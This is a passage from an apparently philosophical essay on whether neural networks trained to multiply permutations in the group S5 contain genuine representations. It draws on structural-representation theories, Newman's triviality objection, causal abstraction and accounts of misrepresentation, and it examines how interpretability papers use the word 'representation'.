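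### Representations in plants

We still have to deal with Morgan's examples from plants even if we reject his claim about detectors. Nearly all organisms have a circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Gallistel himself counts the clock as a functioning homomorphism. In the plant *Lavatera cretica*, the clock helps the leaves turn overnight towards where the sun will rise, and they can continue to do this for several days in the dark. In *Arabidopsis*, it helps the plant prepare chemical defences before insects arrive to feed.

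The hours of the day form a group under addition modulo 24. If we picture the cycle of a plant's daily clock as a circle, h hours correspond to a rotation by 15h degrees. These rotations give a group representation of the same kind as the rotations by 72k degrees. A plant that uses its clock to prepare for sunrise therefore exploits the structure of a group, as an S5 network does.

Structure alone doesn't make the clock a representation, though. Morgan describes a Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years and whose clock has a period of 47 hours. This clock also goes round a circle, and it helps regulate the fish's metabolism. But it doesn't respond to anything outside the fish that it helps the fish deal with, so it doesn't meet Gallistel's definition.

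Morgan accepts that the clock in a plant such as *Lavatera* may be a genuine representation, but doesn't think that plants have minds. Morgan takes mental representations to be the states involved in remembering past events, planning and forming mental images. Philosophers often try to identify these states by their use offline, when the thing they represent is absent, but the *Lavatera* clock seems to meet this condition too. So even if an S5 network turned out to contain structural representations, as a plant may, we would need other evidence to show that it has anything in common with a mind.

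### Facchin's doubts

Facchin is less willing to find structural representations. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin adopts four conditions for them from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski and argues that no known neural state meets all four. A vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, and the similarity must guide the system's actions. The similarity must be able to guide them even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, and the system must be able to detect its errors.

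Neighbouring neurons in the brain often respond to neighbouring parts of the body. The resulting maps look like good candidates for representations, but the brain may not use this arrangement. In an experiment that Facchin describes, Hartmann and colleagues gave rats infrared sensors and connected the sensors to the part of the brain that maps the body. Rats whose connections matched the map learned to use the sensors faster, but the others eventually did just as well.

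Facchin also considers activation spaces, which contain all the patterns of activity that a set of neurons can produce. The relations among these patterns often mirror relations among stimuli. But a neuron can't have several firing rates at once, so the patterns never exist together as parts of a single vehicle, and the space is our model of what the neurons can do.

A group representation of S5 assigns a matrix to each of the 120 permutations, but the network processes only one pair of permutations at a time. This is a serious problem for the claim that an S5 network's activity contains a group representation. The lookup tables store values for all 120 permutations, each in a separate row, but the network reads only one row from each table at a time, so it never responds to relations among a table's rows. Cancelling avoids the problem because L(a) and R(b) are present together and the neuron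 responds to their sum.

Even so, the network would struggle to meet Facchin's other conditions. Permutations can't cause anything, so in one sense they never influence its states, but that would be true of any network. A more informative test is whether the network can consider a permutation that isn't in its input, and it can't. It also can't detect its own errors. The training procedure detected them by comparing the network's answers with the multiplication table, but training is over by the time researchers study the network.

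The conditions may be too strict. Facchin argues against Morgan that a detector's similarity to its target cannot guide action offline, because the similarity depends on timing that no longer matches offline. The *Lavatera* clock looks like a counterexample. It keeps time with the sun for days in the dark, when the sun has no effect on it, and that is why it is useful.

### Content without a mind

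We don't have to choose between full mental representation and none. Martínez counts states in early visual cortex as having content, although they belong to part of a person's brain and not to the person's thoughts. Artiga distinguishes five increasingly strict definitions of structural representation. Artiga doesn't present them as degrees of content, but we can use them to see how many an S5 network meets if it relies on cancelling.

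| What the definition adds | Artiga's example | Does an S5 network qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| A structural correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states | A cricket's ultrasound detector | Yes |
| The system also uses relations among the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | Yes |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that detect whether other neurons fire together | Yes, the neurons that respond when two numbers fail to cancel |
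| The system performs a variety of mathematical operations on the states | An animal that finds food by comparing its view with a remembered one | Doubtful, since each neuron only adds two numbers and applies the ReLU |
| The system can use the states offline | A rat that plans a route with its place cells | No |

Artiga warns that the later additions alone might explain why we regard the more complex mechanisms as representing. If so, the rat's planning is what makes its place cells a clear case of representation, and the structural correspondence matters less than it seems. The S5 networks, which have the correspondence but don't plan, would then lack the more important feature.

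Part of the difficulty is that calling a representation "mental" can mean several things. We may be asking whether a state has content, whether the content belongs to the system itself or comes from the people who use it, or whether the system has a mind. The answers can differ:

| | Does it have content? | Is the content its own? | Does it belong to a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper map | Yes | No, it depends on mapmakers and readers | No |
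| The clock in *Lavatera* | Yes, on Gallistel's definition | Yes, if natural selection can supply content | No |
| A rat's place cells | Yes, on the usual view | Yes, on most accounts that rely on use | Yes, if rats have minds |

Egan would object to the middle column. She thinks computational theories never show that a system, even an animal's brain, has content independently of our purposes. She wants these theories to explain, among other things, how minds have such content, so she thinks assuming it would be a mistake.

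The S5 networks are the hardest case for deciding whether a network has any content of its own. The researchers chose which label would stand for which permutation, but training selected the network's internal states. A follower of Dretske could therefore say that the input labels get their meaning from the researchers while the internal states have content of their own. Neither claim would give us a reason to think that the network has a mind.

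## How easily a homomorphism can be found

The arguments about content all start from the finding that the S5 networks contain a group representation. In one sense this finding is nearly trivial, because we can define a group representation on the states of almost any large enough network, even an untrained one. We therefore can't learn anything about a network just from knowing that a homomorphism exists.

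### Group representations from random numbers

Suppose a network turns each element h of a group into a list of numbers, E(h), and that these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For each element g, we can define a matrix ρ(g) by saying where it sends each list:

```
ρ(g)E(h) = E(gh)
```

Linear independence leaves us free to choose where each list goes, and our choices then fix what ρ(g) does to every weighted sum of the lists. (If the lists have more entries than the group has elements, we consider only the space that they span.) To check that ρ is a homomorphism, we apply ρ(b) and then ρ(a) to any list:

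```
ρ(a)ρ(b)E(h) = ρ(a)E(bh) = E(abh) = ρ(ab)E(h)
```

Each matrix is invertible, since ρ(g⁻¹) undoes ρ(g). This ρ is the regular representation. It is faithful, and by a standard theorem it contains every irreducible representation of the group.

For addition modulo 3, take three lists with no particular pattern:

```
E(0) = (1, 0, 2)     E(1) = (0, 1, 1)     E(2) = (1, 1, 4)
```

The matrix for 1 has to send E(0) to E(1), E(1) to E(2), and E(2) back to E(0). Only one matrix does this:

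```
ρ(1) = | 0   1    0 |
       | 5   3   −2 |
       | 7   7   −3 |
```

Applying ρ(1) twice gives ρ(2), and applying it three times returns every list to where it started. ρ(1) leaves the sum of the three lists, (2, 2, 7), unchanged, which gives the trivial irrep. The rest of the space is a plane. The trace of the whole matrix is 0 and the trivial irrep contributes 1, so the trace on the plane is −1. This is twice the cosine of 120 degrees, so in suitable coordinates ρ(1) rotates the plane by 120 degrees. Three arbitrary lists therefore give both of this group's irreps over the real numbers.

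The same construction works for S5, which has 120 permutations. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied turns each permutation into a list of 256 numbers and then a list of 128, one for each neuron. Both lengths exceed 120, so random starting weights make the 120 lists linearly independent, and the untrained network has a group representation of S5 that includes the sign and standard irreps. A network that has memorised the multiplication table using arbitrary codes will usually have such a representation too.

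The structure in these cases comes from us, because we used the multiplication table to decide where each matrix sends the lists. If we had used addition modulo 120 instead, the same lists would have given us a group representation of the cyclic group of order 120. The matrices needn't appear anywhere in the weights, and no layer has to apply them.

Training makes the construction harder to carry out. Each of the trained network's tables varies in only 17 directions, so 17 well-chosen lists determine the other 103. Choosing where ρ(g) sends those 17 also fixes where it sends the rest, and the construction works only if those are the right places. It would almost certainly fail if the 120 lists were random points in a 17-dimensional space. It succeeds if the lists contain the entries of the sign and standard matrices, because multiplying by the matrix for g turns the matrix for any h into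 the matrix for gh. A homomorphism on so few dimensions is therefore informative, unlike one on 120 dimensions.

### Some irreps will always turn up

Researchers usually look for the matrix entries of known irreps in a network's weights rather than construct matrices in this way, but this search cannot fail either.

A neuron's list L assigns one number to each group element, so it is a function on the group. Each entry of an irrep's matrices is also a function on the group. A d-dimensional irrep supplies d² of these functions, and those from different irreps are orthogonal, which means that they don't overlap. The irreps of S5 have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so together they supply

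```
1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120
```

independent functions. There are only 120 permutations, so this is as many independent functions as there can be. Every possible list L is therefore a weighted sum of the irreps' matrix entries, whatever numbers it contains.

For example, suppose a neuron in a network that adds modulo 3 receives the numbers 7, 1 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Then

```
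L(k) = 4 + 3 cos 120k° − 1.73 sin 120k°
```

The constant comes from the trivial irrep, and the cosine and sine are entries of the rotation matrices. The sum of squares would give 1 + 4 = 5 functions, but a rotation matrix contains its cosine twice and its sine twice, apart from a sign, so only three are independent. The formula is a small case of Fourier analysis, which breaks down any signal into waves, so someone who looks for irreps in a table of random numbers will find all of them.

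However, the variance in random numbers won't be concentrated in a few irreps. Chughtai and colleagues point out that a d-dimensional irrep should account for d²/|G| of the variance in an untrained network's tables, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. The sign and standard irreps supply 1 + 16 = 17 of the 120 dimensions, so they should account for about 14% of the variance, but in the trained network they account for almost all of it.

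This baseline depends on the irreps in question. The six-dimensional irrep and one of the five-dimensional irreps supply 61 of the 120 dimensions, so random tables would put 51% of their variance there. Explaining half the variance would therefore be meaningless for that pair, though it would be striking for the sign and standard irreps.

Concentration also depends on how the numbers match the multiplication table. Shuffling the labels on the rows of a trained table would leave the numbers unchanged, but we would expect the share belonging to the sign and standard irreps to fall to about 14%. We could still define a regular representation on any 120 linearly independent lists after shuffling their labels.

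Even so, we can't tell from concentration what the irreps are doing in the network. Stander and colleagues found it too, but attributed it to neurons that sort permutations into cosets. Suppose L(a) depends only on which object a moves to place 1. Such functions form a five-dimensional space, with one dimension for the constants and four from the standard irrep. Once we subtract its average, L belongs entirely to the standard irrep, although the neuron only sorts permutations into five sets. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that used cosets of the same ten-element subgroup but concentrated on different irreps in different training runs. Classifying these neurons by irrep would separate circuits that, on their account, behave identically.

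### Newman's objection

A similar problem arose earlier in philosophy. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves us knowing almost nothing about that world.

In Newman's example of shared structure, we draw a dot for each of several people and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The drawing then has the same structure as the people. But any collection with enough members has whatever structure we like under some relation. When we say that the unperceived world has a certain structure under some relation or other, we are therefore saying only how many things it contains. According to Williams, this objection is the source of the current worry that structural correspondences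 are too easy to find to ground content.

The regular representation is an algebraic version of Newman's point. Any 120 linearly independent lists can carry the structure of any group with 120 elements, so to say that they carry the structure of S5 is to say only that there are enough of them.

Russell might have replied that only real relations count, not ones we define by listing the pairs they connect. Newman thinks this restriction is too weak. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and want a relation between the first event and each of the others. We don't have to list the pairs, because we can use the relation of having names from different alphabets. This is a real relation, but a trivial one. Russell would need to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and he couldn't if all we knew about the relations was which things they connected. Newman concludes that we must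 have direct knowledge of at least one definite relation, such as events being next to each other in a causal sequence.

Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman's charge of triviality fails to show that Russell's structural claims are uninformative. We don't have to settle this to discuss neural networks, because we know far more about them than Russell thought we could know about the physical world. We can read every weight and see how each layer combines its inputs. Newman's objection applies to the claim that some mapping turns a network's states into a group representation, but not to the claim that 17 particular dimensions contain nearly all the variance in a particular table.

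### Limiting the mappings with interventions

Similar arguments arose about computation. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that one sequence follows the other. Ian Hinckfuss, John Searle and later Putnam saw that this was too easy to satisfy. A rock passes through different states as it warms in the sun, and we could pair them with the successive states of a program that multiplies permutations. David Chalmers responded with a stricter condition, in which a computation's states have parts. Each part must correspond to a different part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another in the way the computation requires.

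Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this response in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and the algorithm as systems of variables that we can alter. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if altering one of its variables always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network:

```
τ( network's states after change i ) = algorithm's states after change ω(i)
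```

Here τ maps the network's states to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps changes to the network to changes to the algorithm. The equation must hold even for changes that would never occur in normal operation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system carries out an algorithm only if it meets this condition.

The condition excludes the untrained S5 network. Applying ρ(g) to the list for the left-hand element a gives the list for ga, so the answer should change from ab to gab. An untrained network's answers won't follow this rule, but those of a network that has memorised the whole multiplication table will. The change is equivalent to replacing the input a with ga, and the network has also memorised the answer for ga and b. We therefore can't use interventions on the lookup tables to distinguish a network that uses a group representation from one that has memorised the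 answers.

Intervening on states between the input and the answer doesn't solve the problem if we can use any reversible mapping, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, with such mappings and under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer has, for every possible answer, some state that would produce it, and that the network is big enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

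Sutter and colleagues also found in experiments that the mappings worked even for networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that two people found something and that one of them gave it to someone, and must name the other person. The algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. They trained a mapping to locate this variable in a model's activity, copied its value from one sentence to another, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With flexible mappings, the test succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights. Linear mappings came close only in a fully trained model.

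Limiting the mappings therefore makes the test harder to pass, but requiring them to be linear won't rule out every trivial case. The matrices of the regular representation are linear, and in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a misleading result with linear mappings in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a 1, so switching off the carry should make the model answer 81. They found a two-dimensional part of the model's activity that let them control the answer in this way. However, one direction in it distinguished sums that involve a carry from those that don't, while a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by ten. The connection between these two directions apparently came from the mapping rather than the model. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

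This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those directions, though they note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The S5 network does rely on the ρ(ab) part of its activity, but the coset account shows that a network can rely on it without multiplying matrices.

### Limiting the mappings with new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that interventions don't eliminate triviality. They even see a benefit in the 2025 theorem, since we can learn from each mapping how to control the network in terms of the algorithm. They doubt that we can ask for more if we want to explain only a fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't examined, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that.

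Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who has to say whether two pairs match. A pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces, and a pair of different shapes matches a pair of different faces. We might propose that the child judges whether each pair is "same" or "different" and then compares the two judgements. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. A mapping that identified the judgement "same" only for faces would not predict this. They suggest that we may be justified in preferring linear mappings because these are more likely to pick out states that the network itself uses with new inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a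 different currency.

In the S5 networks, we can test both the network and the mapping on new cases. Memorising the training examples doesn't help the network with the 60% of the multiplication table left out of training. We can test the mapping by fitting the matrix ρ(g) to some of the lists and checking whether it sends the others to the right places. In an embedding that varies in 17 directions, 17 lists can be enough to fix the matrix, which leaves 103 to test it. In a random embedding with 120 independent directions, we could fit the matrix to 119 lists and still not know where it should send the last one.

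This has a limit, because a finite group has only so many cases to test. The S5 network has 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, and it cannot accept a permutation of six objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard are prepared to allow very flexible mappings for tasks like this one, where the set of inputs and outputs is fixed. We can still ask how the network would respond to damage, noise or further training. A mapping that follows how the network works should predict this better than one we built from the multiplication table.

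### A ladder of four claims

When researchers say that a network contains a group representation, they could be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A network of which nothing stronger is true |
|---|---|---|
| We can define a homomorphism on the network's states | Enough linearly independent states | An untrained network |
| The weights concentrate on a few irreps | A share of the variance far above d²/\|G\| | A network with a single neuron that detects one coset |
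| We can read the irreps' matrices off the states | One change of coordinates that gives every entry of the matrix for every element | A network with a full set of coset detectors |
| The network computes by multiplying the matrices | A trace of the multiplication through the neurons | – |

From 120 linearly independent lists, a linear readout can extract any numbers we choose, including the matrices of any irrep. The claim that the matrices can be read off is therefore stronger than the claim of concentration only if the readout uses the few dimensions where the weights concentrate. The evidence from S5 supports this narrower claim, but for irreps with more than one dimension, it doesn't yet support the claim about multiplication.

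The philosophical views require different amounts of this evidence. If shared structure is enough for content and we may define the relations however we like, being able to define a homomorphism is enough. An untrained network would then represent S5, but it would equally represent addition modulo 120. Cummins could accept this. O'Brien's view is about relations among the vehicles themselves, so it requires at least concentration, as well as some effect on the system's behaviour.

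Shea, Williams and Gallistel require the system to exploit the correspondence, so for them the group representation supplies content only if the network multiplies the matrices. Egan also needs the network to multiply the matrices before she can describe the states between input and output as the matrices it multiplies.

Dretske's account also covers a network that has memorised the table, so it doesn't depend on any of the four claims. For Facchin, even the claim about multiplication would be too weak, because it doesn't show that the network can use the matrices offline or detect its own mistakes.

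## What the states would stand for, and whether they could be wrong

Suppose we knew that an S5 network exploits the structure of the group, whether by multiplying matrices or by checking whether numbers cancel. We would still have to say what its states are about. Consider the state of the hidden layer when the product of the two inputs is the permutation that swaps the first two of five objects. There are several things it could stand for:

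| Candidate | What the state would stand for | When the state would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The label that the researchers gave this permutation, say label 17 | When the multiplication table lists another label for the two inputs |
| A group element | Whatever occupies this place in the multiplication table | When the inputs multiply to another element |
| A permutation of five objects | Swapping the first two objects | When carrying out the two permutations gives a different rearrangement |
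| A coset or a parity | That the product leaves the object in place 5 alone, or just that it is odd | When the product moves that object, or is even |
| A matrix | A reflection of four-dimensional space | Never, if the state itself supplies the matrix's entries |

If the state stands for whatever matrix we can read off its numbers, it cannot be wrong. It is also unclear which matrix this would be, because Chughtai and colleagues had to change coordinates to recover the matrices of the standard irrep, and another choice of coordinates would have given an equivalent group representation with different entries. We could instead say that the state stands for the matrix it ought to contain, ρ(ab), but then it misrepresents the matrix exactly when it misrepresents the product ab.

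Whether a state stands for the token, the group element or the permutation, it would be wrong for the same pairs of inputs, because tokens, elements and permutations match one to one. We can therefore tell whether it is wrong without knowing which of these it stands for, but we can't use the network's mistakes to find out which.

### Structure leaves several candidates

Structure alone doesn't choose between them either. Take the numbers 0 to 3 under addition modulo 4, and pair each number k with the remainder of 2ᵏ after division by 5:

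| Addition modulo 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

This pairing turns sums into products. For instance, 2 + 3 is 1 modulo 4. The pairing matches 2 with 4 and 3 with 3, and 4 × 3 is 12, or 2 modulo 5, which is the number paired with 1. If we give paired numbers the same label, the two tasks have identical training examples. Training from the same random weights will then produce the same final weights whichever task we had in mind, so one network can do both. It could also combine quarter-turns of a square.

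In *Structural Semantics*, Johnson (2002) holds that a mental state represents an external system if a homomorphism maps the elements of the state to those of the system. Other systems will always pass the same test, so the theory doesn't seem to determine which system the state is about. Johnson calls this the uniqueness problem and defends the theory against it, but concedes that one version of it is not solved by any of the replies in the first four chapters.

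Even if we knew which group the states stood for, we might not know which state stood for which element, because a group can have more than one automorphism. An automorphism matches the group's elements one-to-one with each other and preserves how they combine. In addition modulo 5, for example, doubling every number is an automorphism. It sends 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, and it preserves sums because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

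Take a network whose states are the five rotations by multiples of 72 degrees. We can pair each number k with the rotation by 72k degrees, and then the state at 144 degrees stands for 2. But we can just as well pair k with the rotation by 144k degrees, and then the same state stands for 1. Pairing k with the rotation by 216k or 288k degrees also preserves the addition table, and then the state stands for 4 or 3, respectively. Only the state at 0 degrees has a fixed meaning. It has to stand for 0 because 0 is the identity.

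In S5, every automorphism amounts to renaming the five objects. A state that could stand for swapping the first two objects could therefore stand for swapping any other two. It couldn't stand for cycling three objects, because doing a swap twice restores the original order and cycling three objects twice does not.

S6, the group of permutations of six objects, has automorphisms that do not come from renaming the objects. These exchange the 15 permutations that swap just two objects with the 15 that swap all six objects in three pairs. Based on structure alone, a state in the networks that Stander and colleagues trained on S6 could fit "swap the first two objects" and "swap all six in pairs" equally well.

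Millikan points out that two structures can often be matched in many ways, so we may need to know some of the pairings before we can work out the rest. For addition modulo 5, one pairing is enough. If the state at 144 degrees goes with 2, the state for 2 + 2 must be twice as far round, at 288 degrees.

### What the wiring adds

A network's connections can supply these pairings. Suppose the state at 144 degrees arises when the input labels add up to 2, and the output layer responds by giving label 2 the highest score. Then the state is paired with label 2 rather than label 1. But the connections pair it only with a label, not with a number. If we let label 1 stand for the number 2, label 2 for the number 4, and so on, the network would still give the right answer to every sum.

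Williams discusses a similar worry about language models trained only on text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable that carries messages between two English speakers. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages and then starts replying in place of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, because it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. The S5 networks seem to be in the same position, because they receive labels for permutations but never any objects to rearrange.

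Williams thinks a text-only model could still represent the world, depending on its task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news was slow to spread. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people would write. On this view, training on next-word prediction gives a model the task of predicting what people would write, whereas training on human ratings can give it the task of naming the capital, because that training can reinforce answers for being true.

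Training compared the S5 networks' labels with the correct ones, and nobody rated what the answers meant. Training would have gone the same way if the labels had stood for nothing, so the task itself concerns only labels. A network could in principle represent permutations as a step towards predicting the right label, as Williams thinks a language model might represent real capitals as a step towards predicting words. But his test separately changes how well a network matches each of two competing structures, and he notes that this works only if the structures don't correspond perfectly. Labels and permutations correspond perfectly, so we can't improve a network's match with one without improving its match with the other.

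Grzankowski suggests that Othello-GPT, the model trained on lists of moves, might represent an abstract entity, "the Othello board", rather than any physical board. An S5 network's states could similarly be about elements of an abstract group, which is the same group whether we think of its elements as permutations or as labels. This seems the most reasonable answer for a network that isn't connected to anything else. The case that its states were about shuffled cups would be strongest if training had reinforced answers that matched where the cups ended up.

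Experiments are more useful for working out how specific a state's content is. Grzankowski cites Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's finding that Othello-GPT records whether each occupied square belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Researchers can tell these apart because a black square changes from "mine" to "yours" when the turn passes. We can also distinguish a state that follows the full product from one that follows only its coset or its parity, because many permutations share a coset or a parity.

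Even so, it can be hard to say what a single neuron stands for. Stander and colleagues describe one that is on only when a is even and b is odd. The product is always odd when the neuron is on, but even in only two-thirds of cases when it is off. If being off stood for "the product is even", the neuron would be wrong for 3,600 of the 14,400 pairs, even if the network always answered correctly. If being off stood for "a is odd or b is even", the neuron would never be wrong. It seems better to assign the content to all the sign neurons together, since the output layer combines them and they jointly determine the parity.

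### When a hidden state would be wrong

To say that a hidden state is wrong about the product, we need to know which state is normal for each product. The activity of the hidden layer also varies with a and b separately, so we need a fixed way of reading the product from it. Let h(a, b) be the activity of the 128 neurons, and let D be a linear map that turns it into the 16 entries of a 4×4 matrix. Suppose that for nearly all pairs

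```
D h(a, b) ≈ ρ(ab)
```

where ρ is the standard irrep. The state is then wrong for a particular pair if D gives something close to ρ(c) instead, where c is a different product.

We can't look for such errors in the ρ(ab) part of the activity that Chughtai and colleagues isolated. That part is a linear function of the entries of ρ(ab), so by construction it is the same for all 120 pairs with a given product. Anything unusual the network did on one of those pairs would show up elsewhere in the activity.

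Trained networks are almost always right, but we can create wrong states on purpose. The neuron described earlier detects whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If b moves this object to place 4, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, then L(a) and R(b) are both 2 and the neuron is on. This is correct, because ab does not move the object to place 1. If we reverse the sign of the left table, the neuron receives −2 + 2 = 0 and switches off. Its partner, which has the opposite signs, also receives 0. Both neurons are normally off when the product does move the object to place 1, so the pair is in the wrong state.

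When Stander and colleagues reversed the left table in this way, the average loss rose far above what a network would get by giving every candidate the same score, so the altered networks must have scored some wrong candidates far above the correct one. When they exchanged the two tables instead, the loss was about the same as with equal scores. Reversing a table therefore seems to create false states, while exchanging the tables may mostly create states with little usable information about the product.

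### Content and target

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state like this wrong. Cummins holds that error is a mismatch between a representation's content and its target, which is what it is supposed to represent on that occasion. In his example, a chess program rejects a series of moves because it represents a stalemate when it is supposed to represent the position those moves would produce.

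The same representation can therefore be right in one part of a system and wrong in another. Cummins imagines one of Pavlov's dogs, which hears a bell and forms a representation of food. This is an error if it comes from a mechanism that represents the current sound, but not if it comes from one that represents what the dog expects next.

A target is fairly easy to identify in an S5 network, since training adjusted the hidden layer to provide what the output layer needs to find the product. The content is harder to identify. Cummins wants content to depend on structure and not on use, but if we consider only how the rotations combine, the state at 144 degrees represents 1, 3 and 4 as well as 2, so it would still represent its target if it occurred when the sum was 1. The only possible errors would be confusing 0 with another number. Similarly, an S5 network wouldn't be in error if it swapped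 the wrong two objects.

This may be slightly unfair to Cummins, who is more interested in the structure within a single representation than in relations among several. But Millikan raises the same problem for the chess program, whose representation could stand for any chess position if read the right way. We could reply that the program has a fixed scheme for representing positions. Millikan agrees that a scheme would solve the problem, but she thinks the scheme depends on how the system is designed to read its representations, which makes content depend on use after all.

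On use-based accounts, the successful cases determine what a state represents. Training strengthened the connection between the state at 144 degrees and label 2 because that connection led to right answers, so the state represents 2. If the state occurs when the sum is 1, it misrepresents the sum.

Such accounts face the objection from Cummins that accuracy isn't the same as usefulness. As *More about Error* points out, a small error can be fatal, as when someone eats the wrong mushroom, and a large one can be harmless. A network could also have a harmless error. In the main S5 network, the scores were roughly proportional to 0.509 times the sign character plus 0.767 times the standard character. Suppose the sign neurons get the parity of the product wrong for one pair of inputs while everything else works normally:

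| Candidate | Normal score | Score if the parity is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct product | 3.58 | 2.56 |
| A permutation that differs from it by one swap | 1.03 | 2.04 |
| A permutation that differs from it by a cycle of three objects | 1.28 | 0.26 |

The network still gives the right answer despite having a wrong state, but the correct product's lead over the next-best candidate falls from 2.30 to 0.52.

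If a use-based account counted a state as wrong only when the answer was wrong, it would miss this error. But we can also apply the account to parts of the network. Training gave the sign neurons their own task, raising the scores of permutations with the right parity, and here they fail at it. So the objection shows that we shouldn't equate a state's accuracy with the whole network's success, but it doesn't show that content is independent of use.

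Pairs that the network never saw in training are a harder problem for use-based accounts. Training reinforced right answers for 5,760 pairs, and it would have gone the same way if the other 8,640 entries in the table had been different. So why should the real entries decide whether a state is wrong on one of those pairs? For a fully trained network, we can reply that training reinforced a method that works because it reflects the structure of S5. Early in training, though, the network has only memorised examples. Its answers to new pairs are wrong by the standards of S5, but it is much less clear that its states misrepresent anything.

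### Coarse states and mistaken ones

A state can be correct about the product without identifying it. The sign map sends every odd permutation to −1. If a state with this value stands for "the product is odd", it is correct whenever the product is one of the 60 odd permutations, though it doesn't distinguish between them.

The scoring step of GCR shows the difference between incomplete and incorrect information. With the sign map alone, the correct product ties with the 59 other permutations of the same parity. A network that used only the sign and picked one of these 60 at random would be right one time in 60, but no wrong candidate would score higher than the correct one. If the network computed the wrong parity, 60 wrong candidates would score higher than the correct product.

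The theory of targets complicates this distinction. *More about Error* calls an error "forced" if the system has no representation that could have been correct. A system that can represent only "even" and "odd" can't represent a particular permutation, so its error is forced if its target is the product itself. It can be correct if its target is the product's parity.

Cummins also argues that a representation can be true and still be an error. Suppose a student must choose the best description of a psychological effect, and answers that letters are easier to recognise in words than alone. This is true, but letters are also easier to recognise in pronounceable non-words, and the best description covers both. Likewise, "odd" could be true of a permutation and still be the wrong answer if the task is to identify the permutation.

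We can work out the target of the sign neurons from how the output layer uses them. They favour all permutations of one parity equally, and other neurons determine which of these the network outputs. Their target is therefore the parity, and they represent it correctly. A network that had learned only the sign irrep would get most answers wrong, because its task is to find the exact product, but its hidden states could still represent the parity correctly every time.

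## Where interpretability papers move between the meanings

Most interpretability papers don't address what a network's states stand for, and they can explain how a network finds a product without doing so. But a paper may use "representation" in two or three senses on one page, so readers can mistake a finding in one sense for a finding in another. Baker and colleagues describe a similar habit in neuroscience, where a researcher shows that the activity of some neurons correlates with a property of a stimulus and then calls the activity a representation. People often take this to mean that later stages in the brain use the information.

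### Several senses in one paper

In a footnote, Chughtai and colleagues distinguish their use of "representation" from the usual machine-learning one. The distinction holds in the mathematical parts of their paper, but not throughout. In the related work section, they say they can compare "the learned representations of models" with a known ground truth. This is the usual machine-learning sense, since they are contrasting their method with ways of comparing activation vectors. Later they find that "the progress of representation learning" is similar in the input and output tables. "Representation learning" normally names the field that studies how networks acquire useful activation vectors, but here it describes how the tables come to contain particular irreps.

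The footnote doesn't mention the verb "represent". Chughtai and colleagues write that the seven sign neurons "completely represent" the sign of a, and that after the ReLU they represent a combination of the signs of a, b and ab, "but not any other representation". Here "represent" describes what the neurons' values depend on, while "representation" means a homomorphism.

The phrase "representation space" also has two meanings. Chughtai and colleagues use it for the space spanned by 16 lists of numbers, one for each entry in the standard irrep's matrices. Each list gives that entry's value for all 120 permutations, so the space doesn't depend on any particular network. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on classifying networks' representations, the phrase means the space of a network's activation vectors, which has one coordinate for each neuron. Saying that a network's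 weights lie in representation space is informative in the algebraic sense but trivial in the machine-learning sense, because every activation vector lies in the space of activation vectors.

Chughtai and colleagues use "faithful" for both group representations and explanations, and they also write of "faithful features", meaning faithful irreps. The algebraic property and the explanatory one are independent. The claim that some neurons multiply signs seems to be a faithful explanation, and even Stander's team accepts it, although the sign map isn't a faithful group representation. The standard irrep is a faithful group representation, but GCR is not a faithful explanation of what the neurons do if they work by cancelling.

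These changes of sense are mostly harmless. They cause trouble when a conclusion depends on them, and then we can usually name a premise that would close the gap:

| What the evidence shows | What a paper may go on to say | What would connect the two |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are weighted sums of the entries of ρ's matrices | The network learned ρ | The neurons together determine the whole matrix for every element; if "learned" implies that the network computes with ρ, it also multiplies the matrices |
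| We can find a group representation of G in the network | The network represents G | Some of the network's states stand for elements of G, for example because later layers use them and they can be wrong |
| Either of these | The network discovered or understands group theory | The network has states about general facts, such as the fact that ρ preserves the operation |

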